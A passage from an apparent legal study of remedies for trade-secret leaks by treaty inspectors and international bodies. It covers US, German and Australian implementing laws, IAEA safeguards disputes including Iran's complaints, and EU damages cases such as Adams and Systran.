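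## Compensation under national law in the United States

If State A is the United States, the firm can sue its own government over an OPCW inspector's actions. Congress created this right in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, about eighteen months after the Senate approved the treaty. The main provision, section 6713 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, lets injured firms claim compensation and gives the government several ways to recover the money from those responsible, including sanctions on foreign companies that helped to steal a secret.

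### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets. Monsanto had to give research data to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell its pesticides, and the agency could publish some of the data and use them when it assessed rival products. The Court held that a trade secret is property if state law protects it. The owner's right is mainly a right to exclude others from the secret, so disclosure can destroy it.

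Monsanto won only in part, because the Court also considered what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law promised to protect data that a company had marked as trade secrets, so publishing or using those data could be a taking. After 1978, the law openly allowed some use and disclosure, and a company that still submitted data had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its product. The catalyst firm's position is closer to Monsanto's between 1972 and 1978, because the Convention promises to protect the firm's secrets and the firm has less choice about the inspection than Monsanto had about selling a pesticide.

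In 1991 Carnahan, a lawyer and arms control analyst, considered how this precedent might apply to inspectors in *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution*. He thought a firm could argue that the United States took its secret by ratifying the treaty, by passing a law that opened its plant to inspectors, or by helping with the inspection at which the spying occurred. The firm could then claim under the Tucker Act, the general law on money claims against the federal government. But he expected the government to have a good defence, because it could reply that the inspector or the OPCW had taken the secret and that the government had every reason to expect them to keep their promises.

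Carnahan also thought that American law at the time might allow a suit against the OPCW itself. He expected Congress to prevent such suits, since the firm's lawyers could demand documents about the organisation's internal decisions and embarrass the United States. He preferred a simple administrative procedure in which the American government would pay the firm and then seek repayment from the OPCW.

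One of his models was an agreement among NATO members. When an ally's forces damage property in another member state, the host government pays the owner and the ally reimburses 75% of the payment. On those terms the United States would pay the catalyst firm $40 million and recover $30 million from the OPCW. If it also paid a fifth of the OPCW's costs, it would contribute $6 million of that $30 million, for a total cost of $16 million. Other members would pay the remaining $24 million, which would give them a reason to insist on better security. The final Convention excluded the OPCW's liability for leaks by its staff, so Congress could no longer adopt this kind of cost-sharing in 1998.

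The debate before ratification also concerned the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses against unreasonable searches. The draft treaty allowed one state to demand an inspection almost anywhere in another, and Carnahan cited an estimate that this might affect as many as 50,000 American sites. He thought an owner was bound to refuse eventually. Some commentators suggested requiring government contractors to consent in advance, while others asked whether the chemical industry was so heavily regulated that inspectors needed no warrant.

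The 1998 Act is fairly protective of owners. It lets officials obtain warrants for inspections and forbids the government to make anyone waive a constitutional right as a condition of a contract or benefit. A warrant would make the inspectors' entry lawful, but the firm would still need a separate claim for compensation if an inspector stole a confidential recipe.

Before the Act, a company whose confidential data had been mishandled had poor prospects of compensation. In a 1997 advisory to the chemical industry, the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro mentioned two possible remedies: a takings claim against the government and a suit against an individual federal official who had violated the company's constitutional rights. It warned that both were costly and would probably not cover the whole loss.

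### Suing the United States

The Act removes the defence that Carnahan had foreseen. For takings claims, anything an inspector does "pursuant to or under the color of" the Act or the Convention counts as an action by the United States for a public purpose. Someone acts under colour of a law when he uses or misuses the authority it gives him. An inspector who copies a recipe he has no right to copy can therefore commit a taking for which the United States must pay.

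Takings claims go to the United States Court of Federal Claims, although federal district courts can also hear those of up to $10,000. Claims for torts, which are civil wrongs such as the theft of a trade secret, go only to the district courts. The government may not plead sovereign immunity, a state's usual protection from lawsuits, in either kind of case.

A takings claim looks safer for the catalyst firm than a tort claim. The tort provision covers acts by OPCW employees but does not expressly treat those acts as the government's own, so the Justice Department could argue that the United States owes nothing for a tort by another organisation's employee. The firm could answer that the Act also sets out a policy of recovering money the Treasury has paid for torts by OPCW staff, which would be pointless if the Treasury never had to pay. This is a good answer, but a court would have to accept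 it before awarding damages. The firm also could not simply file both claims at once, because another federal law prevents the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a case while the same claimant has a suit pending elsewhere against the United States over the same facts.

Before filing a takings claim in the Court of Federal Claims, the firm must give a year's notice to the State Department, the United States National Authority. If it files sooner, the court suspends the case until the year is over. During that year, the State Department must pursue whatever diplomatic and other remedies it considers necessary and appropriate. It could demand an investigation by the Director-General or take the dispute to the Confidentiality Commission. The State Department can decide that a remedy is not worth pursuing, but it would know that the government may have to pay if diplomacy fails.

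The waiting period also makes it harder to measure how often firms use the Act. A firm might settle or give up during the year, so a count of lawsuits would miss some complaints.

The Act sets no deadline for claims. The general limit in the Court of Federal Claims is six years, and the notice year does not count towards it. Someone with an ordinary tort claim against the United States must present it to the responsible agency within two years. Section 6713 does not specify whether that rule applies to inspections, so a cautious firm would assume that it does.

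The rules on proof in a takings case help the firm considerably. The firm must first establish a prima facie case that the conduct of an OPCW official or inspector, acting under colour of the Convention, led to its proprietary information being disclosed or taken without authorisation. If it does, the United States must disprove the claim. The court considers the value, availability and significance of the information, and how far it is based on patents, trade secrets or other intellectual property. It also considers whether the technology appeared elsewhere within "a reasonable time after the inspection".

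### The catalyst firm's proof

The firm would first show that the recipe was secret and valuable. It could produce its research records, its employees' confidentiality agreements, and evidence that no patent or scientific paper had disclosed the recipe. The document the inspectors handed over at the end of their visit would show which papers they took. The firm would then present a chemical analysis of the competitor's product and the date it went on sale.

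The private email could decide the case under the American statute, although in the OPCW's investigation it proved only a violation of the handling rules, because nobody could show that the competitor had received the notes. Under the statute, the firm can base its claim on information that someone took without authorisation, and an inspector who sends notes on a recipe to his private account has arguably done that. The United States would then have to find evidence for another explanation, such as laboratory records showing that the competitor had developed the catalyst before the inspection. If the competitor refused to provide any records, that would weaken the government's case rather than the firm's.

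But the firm would have to learn about the email first. If the American government had made the complaint, the OPCW would send it the full investigation report, and the firm would then be suing the government that held its best evidence. The firm could ask the court to order disclosure, but the government might object that the report was classified and that the Convention required it to protect the contents. A judge might let the firm's lawyers read the report under a secrecy order, but the firm could not count on this when deciding whether to sue.

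Without the email, the firm would rely mainly on timing. A rival product that appeared eight months after the inspection would be consistent with a leak. One that appeared after two weeks would suggest that the competitor had the recipe before the inspection, because setting up production takes time. The statute lists timing as only one of several factors, and a court might reasonably want some evidence about the inspector as well.

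The case would be harder still if the inspector had memorised the recipe and sold it a year later while on holiday, because the government could argue that the sale was a private act and not one under colour of the Convention. The firm would reply that the misuse began when he used his authority as an inspector to learn the recipe.

Even if the firm won, it might not receive $40 million. Just compensation normally means the market value of the property when the government took it, not every loss that followed. If the firm's estimate is based on losing $8 million a year for five years, a buyer would pay less than $40 million for that income because most of it would arrive later. A buyer who wanted a 10% annual return would pay about $30 million. If the government proved that the competitor would have found the catalyst within two years anyway, the figure would fall to about $14 million. The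 court would normally add interest for the delay in payment.

### Recovering the money from those responsible

The Act makes it US policy to recover everything the Treasury pays for torts and takings by OPCW staff. If an inspector acted at the direction of his own government and that government refuses to reimburse the United States, the Attorney General can sue it in Washington. He or she can also seek the money in international tribunals and in the courts of the inspector's own country. These powers would be useful if State B's intelligence service had recruited an inspector from State B. If the inspector came from a third country and acted only for money, the United States could not sue any government in Washington.

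The firm can sue the competitor in an American court as well as bringing any claim against the United States. It would have to show that the competitor acquired or used the firm's property without authorisation as a result of a tort by an inspector or an American official, but not that the competitor had asked for the recipe. This provision does not mention OPCW employees outside the inspection team, so it would probably not help if a clerk in The Hague had leaked the file. The court would also need jurisdiction over the competitor, which might have no business in the United States.

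The government's other way to recover money is economic pressure. If a court holds the United States liable for an inspector's conduct, the Act requires sanctions on the inspector and anyone who helped him.

| Target | Condition | Main sanctions | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW employee or other foreign person | A court has held the United States liable for that person's conduct | Frozen assets, no loans from American banks, no controlled American exports | Ten years |
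| Foreign person or company | It knowingly assisted, encouraged or induced that person to disclose the secret | The same | Ten years |
| Foreign state | The President determines that there is persuasive information that it knowingly did so | An end to arms sales and most aid, no controlled American exports | Five years |

The government may suspend the sanctions if the target pays full compensation to the United States. A competitor that depended on American equipment or bank loans might well pay $30 million to keep its access to them, but one that sold only in State B and borrowed from local banks could ignore the sanctions. The President can also waive sanctions against a state for national security reasons, so a close ally would probably face little risk from them.

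These provisions have some odd gaps. A competitor that paid for the recipe would face sanctions for inducing the leak. If the inspector sent the recipe unasked, the sanctions would apparently not apply to a competitor that used it, because the competitor would not have assisted or encouraged him. The firm that owned the recipe could still sue. It is also unclear whether the sanctions would apply if the government settled the case, because a court would not have held the United States liable.

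The law treats inspectors more harshly. An inspector can be sanctioned for "actions or omissions" even if he meant no harm, so a careless one could have his American assets frozen for ten years. An inspector who was not careless could also be sanctioned, because the United States can lose a takings case by failing to disprove the firm's claim. It is reasonable to put that burden on the government when deciding whether it should compensate a company, since it can spread the cost, but the outcome is a poor basis for punishing an individual who was not a party to the case. An inspector punished this way would have a stronger due process complaint than Brendan Whelan had against the OPCW.

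The Act also bars current and former OPCW employees from entering the United States if they wilfully disclosed an American firm's secrets and the disclosure caused a loss for which a court found the United States liable. The ban also covers people who trade in such secrets, and the officers and controlling shareholders of companies involved in the disclosure. Their spouses and minor children are barred too, even if they knew nothing about the disclosure.

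Criminal punishment is possible in principle. A separate section of the U.S. Code, *Confidentiality of information*, generally exempts business secrets obtained under the Convention from freedom of information requests. It also provides for the forfeiture of offenders' property, and the Code extends its provisions to employees of the Technical Secretariat. American prosecutors would still need the Director-General to waive an inspector's immunity. Pillsbury Madison & Sutro noted that the terms of ratification provided for withholding American funding from the OPCW if it refused a waiver for someone who had misappropriated a company's secrets. Few other countries contribute enough for such a threat to matter. The threat could help an injured firm, but it also subjects the OPCW to the pressure that immunity is supposed to prevent.

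### Germany, Australia and other countries

Germany chose a simpler form of compensation. The government bill, published in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Ausführungsgesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 13. Januar 1993* (1994), makes the German state liable for harm by an inspector as if one of its own officials had caused it. The injured party applies to the federal export office, or to the regional defence administration if the inspection took place at a defence site, and can enforce the claim in the ordinary courts. The government modelled the provision on its law implementing an earlier treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The implementing law dates from August 1994, and parliament amended it in February 2024 through the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2024).

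The German bill is broader than the American Act in that it extends the state's liability to harm that an inspector causes outside his inspection work. This might cover a theft from the plant's offices in the evening, but a court might be less willing to apply it to a sale in State B a year later. The bill does not require a year's notice, but it does not shift the burden of proof either, so a German catalyst firm would have to prove its case under the ordinary rules. If the inspector had only been negligent, German law on official liability would normally require the firm to seek compensation from others first, such as the competitor.

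Australia punishes disclosure by its own officials but does not accept liability for leaks by inspectors. The *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* provides for up to two years in prison for officials and consultants who reveal information they obtained under the Act, but this penalty does not apply to OPCW inspectors. The next section provides that nothing in the Act makes Australia liable for what the OPCW or its inspectors do when implementing the Convention there. The Act is still in force, and a later version on the Federal Register of Legislation retains both sections.

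The Australian exclusion covers only liability under that Act, so a firm could try to bring a claim under other law. Australia's constitution requires "just terms" when the federal government acquires property, but a firm would struggle to show that Australia had acquired a recipe that an international official stole for a foreign company. The American Act avoids this problem by treating the inspector's conduct as the government's own.

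Several other countries punish officials who disclose secrets. *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) cites maximum prison terms of ten years in South Africa and two in the United Kingdom, and a prohibition on disclosure in Canada. These laws may deter a civil servant from selling a company's declaration, but a conviction would not compensate the company.

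### Moving the loss to taxpayers

American and German law voluntarily make the inspected state responsible for compensating victims on its territory, a rule the OPCW's Preparatory Commission failed to agree on in the 1990s. A large country can afford this. A $40 million payment shared equally among 150 million American taxpayers would cost each about 27 cents. In a country with one million taxpayers, it would cost each $40, which may make a small state with a few valuable chemical plants reluctant to pass such a law.

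Compensation paid from taxes spares the firm a loss it would otherwise bear alone. But unless the government can recover the money, only taxpayers in the firm's country pay for the leak, even though people in every country benefit from the ban on chemical weapons.

Making the home state pay also gives it a reason to prevent leaks. Its officials accompany the inspectors and can object to irrelevant requests. The German bill requires these escorts to consider the firm's legitimate interests, including the protection of confidential data. A government has much less control over the files in The Hague, where it can only press the OPCW to improve security.

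A firm's protection therefore depends heavily on where its plant is. Suppose an inspector visits plants in the United States, Germany and Australia and sells a recipe from each to a competitor. The American firm could bring a claim that the government would have to disprove, and the German firm could sue the state under the ordinary rules of proof. The Australian firm would have no claim under Australia's implementing law, and would have to pursue the competitor or ask the government for a voluntary payment.

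## Damage claims against the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting checks and inspections, called nuclear safeguards, to verify that states are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept these safeguards in an agreement with the IAEA.

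Unlike the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex, these agreements do not exclude liability for leaks by staff. A state can claim damages from the IAEA, and can probably take the claim to a tribunal whose decision binds both sides. No state is publicly known to have claimed damages over a leak. Iran has complained about leaks since 2005, but it has responded by cooperating less rather than by seeking compensation.

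### The duty of secrecy and the damage clause

The IAEA bases its comprehensive safeguards agreements on a model text, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 5 requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may give specific information about a country only to its Board of Governors, a group of member states that oversees it, and to staff who need it for their work. It may publish summaries about nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree.

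A state can also keep its most sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors must go to read it. If a plant has a commercially sensitive process step, the state can ask for a separate accounting zone around it, presumably so that inspectors can measure the material going in and out without studying the step itself.

Under paragraph 17, a claim for damage caused by safeguards, whether by the state against the IAEA or by the IAEA against the state, "shall be settled in accordance with international law". The clause excludes only damage from a nuclear incident, such as an accidental release of radiation, so it covers an ordinary theft of trade secrets.

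The clause refers the parties to the general law of responsibility and does not guarantee compensation. Under that law, a state would have to show that the IAEA had broken its duty of secrecy and that the breach had caused the damage.

Suppose the firm in State A made nuclear fuel instead of chemicals. An IAEA inspector emails notes on the firm's secret process to his private account and later, while on holiday, sells them to the competitor in State B, again costing the firm $40 million. State A could argue that an organisation taking every precaution would have blocked private email. The IAEA could reply that no precaution stops a determined thief, and that the sale did not result from safeguards because the inspector was on holiday. Either side might win, whereas a claim by State A against the OPCW would fail before anyone examined the precautions.

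Only the state and the IAEA are parties to the agreement, so the firm would again need its government to bring the claim and pass on the money.

### Binding arbitration

*Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) explains that safeguards agreements provide for arbitration because no court could otherwise settle a dispute between the IAEA and a state over an agreement. National courts have no jurisdiction over the IAEA, and only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice.

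Under paragraph 22 of the model agreement, either side can demand arbitration if negotiation fails. Each side appoints an arbitrator, and those two elect a third as chairman. If one side has not appointed anyone after 30 days, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment, so the IAEA could not escape a claim by refusing to take part. The OPCW can escape a claim this way, because arbitration under its confidentiality procedures requires both sides' consent.

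It is not quite certain that the tribunal could award damages for a leak. Paragraph 22 covers disputes about the "interpretation or application" of the agreement, but paragraph 17 has its own rule for damage claims and does not mention arbitration, so the IAEA might argue that the parties must settle such claims some other way. State A seems to have the better argument, because a dispute over whether the IAEA took every precaution is a dispute about how it applied paragraph 5. Paragraph 22 also has only one exception, which covers certain findings by the Board, not damage claims.

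State A could find it harder to collect damages than to win them. The agreements give the IAEA's property and funds immunity, so State A might have to rely on the organisation's willingness to pay. Ignoring a binding award would be embarrassing for the IAEA because it depends on states honouring their agreements.

According to Rockwood, nobody had used arbitration in implementing safeguards by 2013, whether over a leak or anything else. No case since then is publicly known.

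### Procedures for breaches of confidentiality

In May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access in states that accept it (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Article 15 requires the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" for protecting secrets, with procedures for breaches and alleged breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically. A state can also ask for managed access, which hides proprietary information while still letting inspectors do their work.

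Article 15 does not specify who investigates a suspected breach or whether the complaining state sees the result. The OPCW's published Policy on Confidentiality specifies both. A complaining state therefore has clearer rights to an investigation by the OPCW, but better prospects of compensation from the IAEA. The protocol adopts the safeguards agreement's provisions wherever they are relevant and compatible, so the damage and arbitration clauses should also cover leaks from the additional inspections.

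### Iran's complaints

*The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (IAEA, 1974) contains the same clauses on secrecy, damage and arbitration, which have been in force since 15 May 1974. Iran could have invoked them at any point in its long dispute with the IAEA over disclosed information.

In September 2005 Iran complained that Western media always obtained the Director General's confidential reports before the Board met. It repeated the complaint in a letter that the IAEA published at its request, *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Iran also objected to the amount of technical detail in the reports and in briefings for member states, and asserted a right to request new or revised policies and procedures for protecting its information. That October, a spokesman for its atomic energy organisation warned that Iran would review its dealings with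 the IAEA unless the disclosures stopped, but said activities under the safeguards agreement would continue, according to *Iran urges IAEA to halt disclosure about confidential information* (2021) by IRNA, Iran's state news agency.

*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025) gives the agency's account of the best documented incident, which occurred in 2025. After an inspection of the Fordow enrichment plant on 14 May, inspectors took some pages of a design document to Vienna instead of returning them to the IAEA's working space at the plant. The IAEA gave the pages back on 26 May and told Iran the next day that it regretted the oversight. In August, Iran wrote that two inspectors had breached the safeguards agreement and that it no longer accepted them. The IAEA called this unjustified, because the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security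 and the incident "did not involve any breach of confidentiality". The Washington Times (2025) quotes an Iranian government spokeswoman as saying that inspectors had transferred two documents to Vienna in early May.

Both sides may be right. Taking pages to IAEA headquarters does not disclose them to an outsider, but it could still break a rule that the pages must stay at the plant. The OPCW might treat such a mistake as a violation of confidentiality obligations rather than a breach. The IAEA's published answer addresses only whether there was a breach.

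The IAEA also judged its own inspectors' conduct and published its conclusion in one paragraph of a quarterly report. There is no public sign of a separate investigation report on Fordow or the earlier press leaks. The OPCW, by contrast, published its findings against Henderson and Whelan.

Iran widened its accusations in 2026. IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026) reports Iran's claim that earlier breaches had exposed information that others used to sabotage nuclear sites. In November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation accused Director General Rafael Grossi of passing information to the country's enemies, according to *İran*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. Ten days later the foreign ministry blamed American and European pressure for the repeated early release of reports to Western media, according to *US & European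 Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Iran is right that IAEA reports leak. The agency circulated a confidential report on Iran to member states on Friday 13 November 2026, and *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) quoted from it the same day. The report mentioned a letter in which Iran stressed the need for confidentiality after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme.

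### Whether Iran had a claim for damages

The press leaks would be a weak basis for a damages claim. Any member state that receives a report can pass it to a journalist, so Iran would have to show that IAEA staff had leaked it or that the IAEA had been careless. The loss would also be hard to identify. The Board made the report on the Fordow incident public eight days after its date, so an early leak would have made it public only about a week sooner.

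Iran's objection to the level of detail is more promising. The IAEA may give the Board specific information only as far as the agency's work requires, and a tribunal could decide whether a report on Iran's enrichment plants had exceeded that limit. If the Board had published a report without Iran's consent, Iran could also argue that the safeguards agreement did not allow publication. The IAEA would answer that the Board needs technical detail to judge whether a country is keeping its commitments. If Iran won, a ruling that future reports must contain less detail would probably help it more than money would.

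In the Fordow case, the IAEA has admitted the main facts, so Iran would have little to prove about what the inspectors did. But Iran would have to show that someone outside the IAEA saw the pages during the twelve days before their return, and that the disclosure caused damage. Otherwise Iran could expect little more than an apology, and the IAEA has already expressed regret.

Sabotage could cause very large losses, but Iran would have to link a particular disclosure to a particular attack. The saboteurs might have obtained the same information from satellite images or an Iranian employee. If the sabotage released radiation, the IAEA could also argue that the damage came from a nuclear incident, which the damage clause excludes.

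Iran may have had other reasons not to bring a claim. To prove its losses, it would have to reveal more about its nuclear programme, and the IAEA could bring its own claims under the same clause. There is no public sign that Iran has asked the IAEA for damages or sought arbitration.

### Reducing cooperation instead

Iran's rejection of the two inspectors was the step most closely connected with a complaint about confidentiality. The safeguards agreement allows a state to object to an inspector at any time without proving a breach, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. The IAEA described the two inspectors as experienced and could no longer use them in Iran, but it could have sent others.

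Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the United States joined in, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. The larger break came in July, when Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) gives Iran's reasons as security concerns and the IAEA's failure to condemn the strikes, not a leak. The IAEA replied that nothing could justify suspending the agreement.

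According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the two sides agreed in September 2025 on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites, but Iran ended that deal after the Board passed a critical resolution in November. In a February 2026 letter quoted by PBS, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". By then it had let inspectors into almost all the undamaged sites at least once, but in November 2026 it still refused access to the bombed ones.

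Iran therefore provides only limited evidence of how a state responds to leaks, because the war would probably have disrupted inspections even without any leaks. But its conduct suggests what can happen when a state withdraws cooperation. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month. In November 2026, about seventeen months after the attacks began, it still could not verify Iran's stockpile, some of which is close to weapons grade. It had also never visited an enrichment plant in Isfahan province that Iran had declared in 2025. Other governments have to plan for the possibility that some of the uranium is missing.

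Iran's refusal has also had consequences for Iran. In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report it to the United Nations Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any action by the Council, so new penalties are unlikely, but the dispute has moved to bodies where Iran needs political support. Iran could not take it to arbitration, because the arbitration clause excludes disputes over the Board's findings that the IAEA cannot verify a country's nuclear material. That exclusion would not have applied to a claim about a leak.

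Withdrawing cooperation is a poor substitute for compensation. It lets the injured state act at once without proving anything, keeps further secrets from inspectors who might leak them, and puts pressure on the IAEA. But if State A shut out inspectors over the stolen fuel process, the firm would still have lost $40 million. It might also lose its supplies of nuclear material, since members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may not send such material to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will apply to it there.

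The harm from shutting out inspectors also depends little on the harm from the leak. Other countries lose the same assurance whether the secret was worth $40 million or nothing, and a government that wants to hide a weapons programme can use a leak as an excuse. State A could instead reject the inspector, keep its sensitive design documents in the country, and begin arbitration while inspections continued. Even a small award would help other states, because the tribunal would have to decide what "every precaution" requires.

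## European Union cases in which a public body paid for a leak

A firm that loses a trade secret through the OPCW or the IAEA needs its government to bring any claim. If a European Union (EU) institution causes the loss, the firm can sue in its own name, and the judgment binds the institution. National courts generally cannot hear such claims against the EU or other international organisations, but the EU's own courts in Luxembourg, the Court of Justice and the General Court, can hear those against the EU. The EU can also afford to pay, since a $40 million award would be about 0.02% of its yearly budget of around €190 billion.

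### The test for damages

Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to compensate for damage that its institutions or staff cause in the performance of their duties. In *European Commission v Systran SA* (2013), the European Court of Justice listed three conditions that a claimant must meet: the institution acted unlawfully, the claimant suffered damage, and the unlawful conduct caused that damage.

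The unlawful conduct must also amount to a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives rights to individuals. White explains in *The Judgment of the Court of First Instance* that breaking the rule can be enough if it leaves the institution little or no choice. Otherwise, the claimant must show that the institution manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of its discretion. The treaty's ban on disclosing professional secrets, now in Article 339, leaves officials little choice. It covers information about companies and continues to bind officials after they leave office.

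If the inspector who emailed himself the catalyst recipe had worked for the European Commission, the EU's executive, the firm in State A would have a good argument that he had broken a clear rule. But it would still have to prove that the competitor got the recipe from him. The OPCW's investigators could not prove this, and EU law has no equivalent of the American rule on the burden of proof.

### Adams and Hoffmann-La Roche

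In February 1973 Stanley Adams, an employee of the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, wrote to the European Commission that the company was breaking European competition rules. He asked it not to connect his name with the matter, and later sent it copies of internal documents. The European Court of Justice's *Stenlijs Džordžs Adamss pret Eiropas Kopienu Komisiju* (1985), a Latvian translation of the judgment in *Adams v Commission*, describes what happened next.

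In October 1974, a year after Adams had left Roche, Commission officials visited the company's offices in Paris and Brussels and tried to obtain the same documents that he had sent to the Commission. The staff denied knowing about them. The officials then handed over copies from which they had removed marks that they thought might identify the source. Roche confirmed that the documents were genuine and concluded from the copies that Adams was the most likely informant.

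On 8 November a lawyer for Roche visited the Commission and explained the Swiss law on economic espionage. He suggested that if the Commission identified its informant, Roche would cooperate and would not seek a prosecution. Otherwise, he warned, the company would have to file a criminal complaint. The officials thought he was bluffing, and after nearly a month they refused to discuss where the documents had come from. They did not tell Adams about the threat.

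Adams was living in Italy by then. Swiss police arrested him on 31 December as he crossed the border with his family, and held him in solitary confinement. His wife killed herself in January after the police questioned her. He got out on bail in March, and a Swiss court later gave him a one-year suspended sentence.

The Court of Justice held that the Commission owed Adams a duty of confidentiality, which continued after he left Roche. The most obvious disclosure came in February 1975, when a senior official confirmed to Roche's lawyer by telephone that Adams was the informant, but the Court did not base liability on it. Adams had by then admitted this to the police and had arranged for someone to ask the Commission for help, which it could hardly give without confirming his role. The Court called the handover of the copies imprudent but did not decide whether that alone would have made the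 Commission liable.

The Commission's decisive fault was failing to warn Adams. After the lawyer's visit, it knew that Roche was determined to find the informant and have him prosecuted, so it had to do everything it could to alert him. Adams had left no address, but his first letter had mentioned a plan to start a meat business near Rome, and the Commission never tried to find him. An organisation can therefore be liable for how it responds to a leak. If the OPCW were subject to the same rule and learned that a competitor was about to buy the catalyst recipe, it would have to warn the firm promptly, since the firm might still be able to get a court order against the buyer.

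Adams sued in 1983, more than eight years after the lawyer's visit, although the time limit for claims is five years. The Court let the case proceed because he had first learned of the visit from the Commission's written defence. This precedent is useful to anyone whose loss results from events inside an institution. The case also shows why access to a court matters, since the decisive fact came out only because he had sued.

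The Court then halved Adams's damages because he had also been negligent. He had not warned the Commission that the documents could identify him, had not asked how it would use them, and had returned to Switzerland without checking whether it was safe. Fabri (2012), in *The Price of Whistle blowing*, calls this reduction outrageous. He argues that Adams had no right to follow a confidential investigation, and that informants sensibly keep contact to a minimum. His criticism is persuasive about the journey to Switzerland, because the Commission knew of a specific threat and Adams did not. But Adams knew better than the Commission who inside Roche had received the documents, and a short warning from him might have prevented the handover.

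The amount Adams received is unclear. The Court gave the parties nine months to agree on a sum, but a British minister told Parliament in June 1986 that the Commission was still studying Adams's figures (Hansard 1986). Fabri quotes a Wikipedia entry that puts the payment at £200,000, about 40% of Adams's total costs, but the entry dates the agreement to 1985, which must be too early. The Commission had also voluntarily paid him £25,000 in 1980, according to Hansard (1984), which describes him as a Maltese citizen. Malta did not join the EU until 2004, so claimants need not be from a member state.

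### Leaks from anti-fraud investigations

A leak can also harm the people under investigation. Yves Franchet had been director-general of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and Daniel Byk one of its directors. The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, investigated contracts between Eurostat and various companies. In 2002 and 2003, without informing the two men, OLAF sent files implicating them to the judicial authorities in Luxembourg and France. Details reached the press.

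The Court of First Instance (2008), now the General Court, ruled in *Franchet and Byk v Commission* that OLAF had publicly treated Franchet and Byk as guilty, partly through leaks to the press. This violated the presumption of innocence and OLAF's duty to keep its investigations confidential. The Commission had also violated the presumption of innocence, in particular through a press release in July 2003. The court did not need to decide whether the allegations were true.

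It awarded them €56,000 in total for their feelings of injustice and the damage to their reputations. They had asked for €1 million, according to Courthouse News, so they received less than 6% of their claim, about the same proportion as Brendan Whelan received from the OPCW.

White, who was a legal officer at OLAF, notes that the Commission did not appeal. White expected the ruling to change OLAF's procedures. One of the breaches was OLAF's failure to inform its Supervisory Committee before sending the files, and White predicted that OLAF would now have to consult the committee in advance. This prediction is weak evidence that liability makes organisations more careful, but it carries some weight because White worked inside the organisation that had lost.

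Later awards for the disclosure of personal information have also been modest. In October 2025 the General Court ordered the Commission to pay a Greek researcher €50,000 over an OLAF press release, as reported in Agence Europe's *EU General Court orders European Commission to pay Greek scientist €50,000* (2025). In 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union awarded €2,000 to Marian Kočner, a Slovak businessman, after newspapers published intimate conversations from data that Europol, the EU's police agency, had handled. These sums compensated for distress and damage to reputation, which judges can estimate without accounts or sales figures. A firm claiming lost profits would need much more detailed proof.

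### Claims that failed on the source or the cause

IMG, an organisation that had run EU-funded aid projects, lost its case because nobody could establish who had leaked an OLAF report about it. News magazines described the report's contents soon after it had gone to national authorities and the Commission. The Commission investigated but never found the source, according to the European criminal law journal eucrim. The General Court held that it could not attribute the leak to the Commission (Wahl, *GC Rules on Liability in Case of Press Leaks of OLAF Reports*). It also rejected the argument that the Commission should have publicly condemned the leak.

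Kočner avoided this problem because a special rule makes Europol and the member state concerned jointly liable for unlawful data processing. eucrim's *Court of Justice Establishes Joint and Several Liability* reports that a claimant needs to show only that the processing took place during their cooperation, not which of them was responsible. The rule covers personal data, so it would not help a firm whose recipe was stolen, but a similar rule for business secrets would help firms whose information passes through several offices.

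The journalist Hans-Martin Tillack knew who had passed on information about him, but failed to prove that this caused the damage he claimed. OLAF had publicly accused him of bribing an official for a memo, and had given the Belgian and German authorities information that led to his arrest. The court found no sufficiently direct causal link between OLAF's message to the Belgian authorities and the damage, as quoted in a news report archived by News Sniffer. As in Tillack's case, the Swiss authorities made their own decision to arrest Adams, but a warning from the Commission could have kept him out of Switzerland.

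### A software firm's business secrets

The case closest to the catalyst theft concerned Systran, a French company that made translation software. The Commission had used versions of the software since 1975. In 2003 it invited bids to maintain and improve its version, and gave part of the work to another firm. Systran objected that this would infringe its rights. In 2007 it sued for about €50 million, claiming that the Commission had infringed its copyright and disclosed its technical know-how to the other firm.

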